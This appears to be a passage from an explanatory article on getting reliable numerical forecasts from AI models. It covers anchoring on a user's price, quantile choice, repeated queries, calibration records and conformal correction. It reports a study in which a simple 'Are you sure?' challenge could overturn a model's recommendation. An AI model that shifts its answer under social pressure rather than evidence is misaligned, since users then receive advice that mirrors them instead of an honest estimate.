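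Cohen and Hage-Youssef write that a simple "Are you sure?" can overturn a recommendation. But every challenge in their experiment also included a price and its source, so the results don't show whether the question alone would have that effect. They ran the full experiment on only two small models and one product. They dropped a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, after the first design because its answers were unstable.

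### What a user can do

The pricing results suggest that users should get the model's estimate before mentioning a figure of their own. A user who doubts the estimate can ask the model to list its weakest assumptions, or can supply a missing fact, such as last year's sales, without proposing an answer.

Writing down one's own estimate first is also useful because it shows how far the advice moved the final answer, as it did for the managers in the Nvidia experiment. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, adds that much of the value of forecasting comes from the process, which makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together. This holds even though the best AI systems now match superforecasters in some tournaments.

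The request should name the quantile that the decision depends on. The shop needs the 90th percentile of demand, which an average or a "range" doesn't provide. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), models forecast the results of economic studies. Choosing the most promising 10% by the 90th percentile instead of the average forecast would change between 21% and 40% of the choices. Those changes aren't all improvements, since a high upper quantile can also mean that the study's result is likely to be noisy. Wider intervals generally came with larger errors, so the width of an interval was of some use in judging how far off a forecast might be.

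Asking the same question in several new conversations shows how much the answer varies by chance and keeps earlier figures from influencing later answers. When no price was suggested, Claude's T-shirt prices had a standard deviation of $4.72 across 1,000 separate requests. Averaging five answers would reduce the random error to about $2. But a model's answers can share most of their error, as they did on Fermi questions, so close agreement doesn't justify a narrower range.

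Only a record of past estimates and outcomes can show whether a model's ranges are wide enough for a particular use. A calibrated model's 90% intervals should miss the true value about 2 times in 20. The table shows the probability of at least 5 misses in 20 independent forecasts.

| True coverage of the 90% intervals | Chance of at least 5 misses in 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 75% | 59% |
| 50% | 99% |

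Twenty forecasts are therefore enough to detect intervals as bad as the one in the ordering example, but often too few to detect the milder overconfidence of the better models in QuantSightBench. That milder overconfidence matters less for the shop's costs.

The shop can also use the record to correct its orders, with a one-sided version of conformal calibration, which widens new intervals according to past misses. For each past product, the shop subtracts the model's median from actual demand and divides the result by the distance between the model's median and its 90th percentile. With 20 similar products, the shop takes the 19th-lowest ratio and multiplies the same distance in the next forecast by that ratio. If the model's ranges are always as narrow as in the example, this ratio will be around 2.5. The shop would then add about 38 units to the median instead of 16 and order 138. With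 only 20 products the ratio is imprecise, and it may not apply to a new kind of product.

The record should include a simple alternative to the model's estimate, such as last year's figure. In one test in *Predictive Credit*, 109 of 111 forecasts with a stated direction predicted that a change would improve the result, and 58.6% of the 111 were right. Always predicting an improvement would have been right 57.7% of the time, so a user without that comparison might have overestimated the forecasts' skill.
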